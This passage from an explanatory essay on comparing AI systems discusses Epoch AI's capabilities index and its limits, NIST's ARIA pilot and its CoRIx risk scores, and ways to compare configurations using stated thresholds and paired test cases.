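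The index can compare models released years apart, even if the older one was tested only on benchmarks that are trivial for new models. It also makes the weights less arbitrary, since the data determine how informative each benchmark is. But Epoch AI acknowledges several limits in its *FAQ*. A score has no meaning by itself, and it can shift when Epoch adds data about other models. A specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its field. Developers who optimise for benchmarks can also inflate their results.

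A more basic limit is that the formula gives a model with a higher *C* a higher expected score on every benchmark. A real reversal, like the one between A and B, therefore counts as noise. This simplification works well when models mostly rank in the same order across benchmarks, but it removes the information that a buyer with one application needs. For example, the index didn't show Claude Fable 5.2's large lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work.

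Epoch AI has partly addressed this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude models have consistently done better on software than their general scores suggest. They have done worse on mathematics, but that gap may be shrinking and was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

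Epoch AI could in principle add the invoice firm's test to its index, but it would need results from many models, and the firm tested only a few configurations. When Epoch launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks a model can complete. No one has yet found a similar relationship between index points and correct invoices.

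### NIST's field tests and contextual index

NIST's ARIA programme bases its evaluations on applications instead of benchmarks. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary restrictions, and plan trips. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with red teamers who tried to make them break their rules, and with ordinary users.

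Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. It uses a "measurement tree", a method described in *Branching Out* (2025). Individual answers are at the bottom, and each level summarises the one below, so a reader can trace an overall score back to the answers that produced it. The pilot report, NIST (2025), gives these example scores for how far three of the applications fell short of being valid and reliable.

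| Test | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

NIST warns that comparisons between the columns "are not meaningful" because each column has a different application and task, so comparing them is not a sound basis for concluding that the meal planner was the riskiest.

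The numbers support this warning. Each overall score equals the highest of the three above it, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from a short list of fixed prompts. With ordinary users, the meal planner did better than the TV guide. The TV guide's score also seems to depend on a small statistical choice, because the published figures fit a rule that takes the median of users' answers but the mean of annotators' answers. If NIST had used the mean for both, the TV guide's overall score would have been about 3.55 instead of 4.29. Taking the worst result is reasonable for a measure of risk, because good results in one test shouldn't cancel a danger found in another. But a reader who saw only the overall score would not know about these choices.

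The tests with ordinary users were also less realistic than the trials of AI tutors in schools. Participants were asked to imagine, for example, that they wanted to plan a meal, but they didn't have to cook it. They answered questions after a single conversation.

NIST plans to add weights and uncertainty measures to the index. The index isn't an official grade, since NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification. In August 2026, NIST released a draft of a related method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, with comments due by October 6. The method has four stages and helps each organisation build a test around its own goals. In September, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. Both documents should lead to better local tests, but results will be harder to compare as organisations tailor their tests more closely.

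### Comparisons that work now

Evaluators can already compare systems with stated thresholds. Suppose the invoice firm uses one model in two configurations, one for invoices and one for letters.

| Requirement | Invoices | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without changes | 97.7% (needs 95%): met | 80% (needs 70%): met |
| Serious errors that get past all checks | None in 300 (needs none): met | 2% (needs 0.5% or less): missed |
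| Staff time per case | 1.6 minutes (needs under 2): met | 6 minutes (needs under 12): met |

The firm can use the model for invoices but needs a better check for letters. Averaging or ranking the two scores, 97.7% and 80%, would hide this. The hospital can also replace the firm's thresholds with its own. For example, it might decide that two minutes of staff time per claim is too long.

Profiles like this can mislead if evaluators choose the thresholds after seeing the results, so evaluators should publish the thresholds beforehand and explain why they chose them. Counting the thresholds a system meets can't replace reading the profile, because a system will meet more of them if the evaluator sets them leniently.

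Evaluators can also compare two systems within one application by giving them the same cases. Suppose A gets 270 of 300 invoices right and B gets 258. If different invoices had been used for each system, the 95% interval for A's lead of 4 percentage points would run from about −1.2 to 9.2, so B could be the better system. But suppose both systems handled the same 300 invoices, with 18 that only A got right and 6 that only B got right. The standard error of the difference is then

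√(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)²/300) ÷ 300

or 1.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.2. Using the same cases removes much of the chance variation because most hard invoices are hard for both systems. It also holds the grader, the acceptance standard and the receiving software constant.

If many organisations ran the same two configurations, researchers could count how often each one won, without putting the scores on a common scale. Suppose configuration A won in 9 of 12 applications. Two equally good configurations would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven, so this would be only weak evidence that A is better in general. The hospital would learn more by running both configurations on 300 of its own claims.
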